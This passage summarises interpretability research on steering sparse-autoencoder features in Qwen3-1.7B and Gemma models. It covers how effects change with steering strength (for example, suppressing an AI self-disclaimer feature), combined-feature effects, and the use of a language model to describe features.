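Even on the same prompts, a feature can have a different kind of effect as the steering strength increases. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) steered a feature in Qwen3-1.7B that they had labelled "AI self-disclaimer" based on the text that activates it most. Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained such a disclaimer. At a strength of 1,000, none did. At 500, the model answered in the voice of a contemplative philosopher instead of giving the disclaimer, though only a minority of these answers were fully coherent. A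 strength of 500 is about a third of the average length of the residual stream vector, so even this intervention is very large.

A feature with a similar label in Gemma-2-2B gave a clearer result. At a strength of −200, the model stopped giving disclaimers and began to speak as "we", and the text passed every check for coherence. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen then looked for more such changes among the 50 highest-ranked features in Qwen. They found no coherent ones, because steering strong enough to change the style had already degraded the text. Nobody knows how common such changes are, but the Gemma case shows why a feature's description should give the strength at which the researcher observed the effect.

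A feature's context also includes the other features. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen chose three features in Qwen related to philosophy, disclaimers and wonder. Pushing any one of them to −500 left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact. Pushing all three down at once produced sentences with placeholders where the ingredients or tools should have been. The combined push was nearly twice as long as a single one, but random directions that distorted the residual stream by the same amount rarely had this effect. An automated check found placeholders in 7 of 72 answers with the three features and in 6 of 2,400 with random directions. Testing one feature at a time would not have shown that the three together support ordinary answers.

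A feature is harder to describe by its effect when that effect varies with context, because a language model that reads steered text can find a pattern in each set of prompts, even if the sets have nothing in common. *Many Are My Names* (2026) encountered this problem when it used a language model to describe features of Gemma 3 4B. The describing model read text from several groups of prompts, with the feature steered up and down, and at first it tended to write a separate explanation for each group. The researchers then asked it for the single most coherent effect across all the groups, with notes on how each group differed. Because this could lead the describing model to invent a common effect, they also checked the features by hand and could classify one as "Indistinct" if its effects had too little in common.
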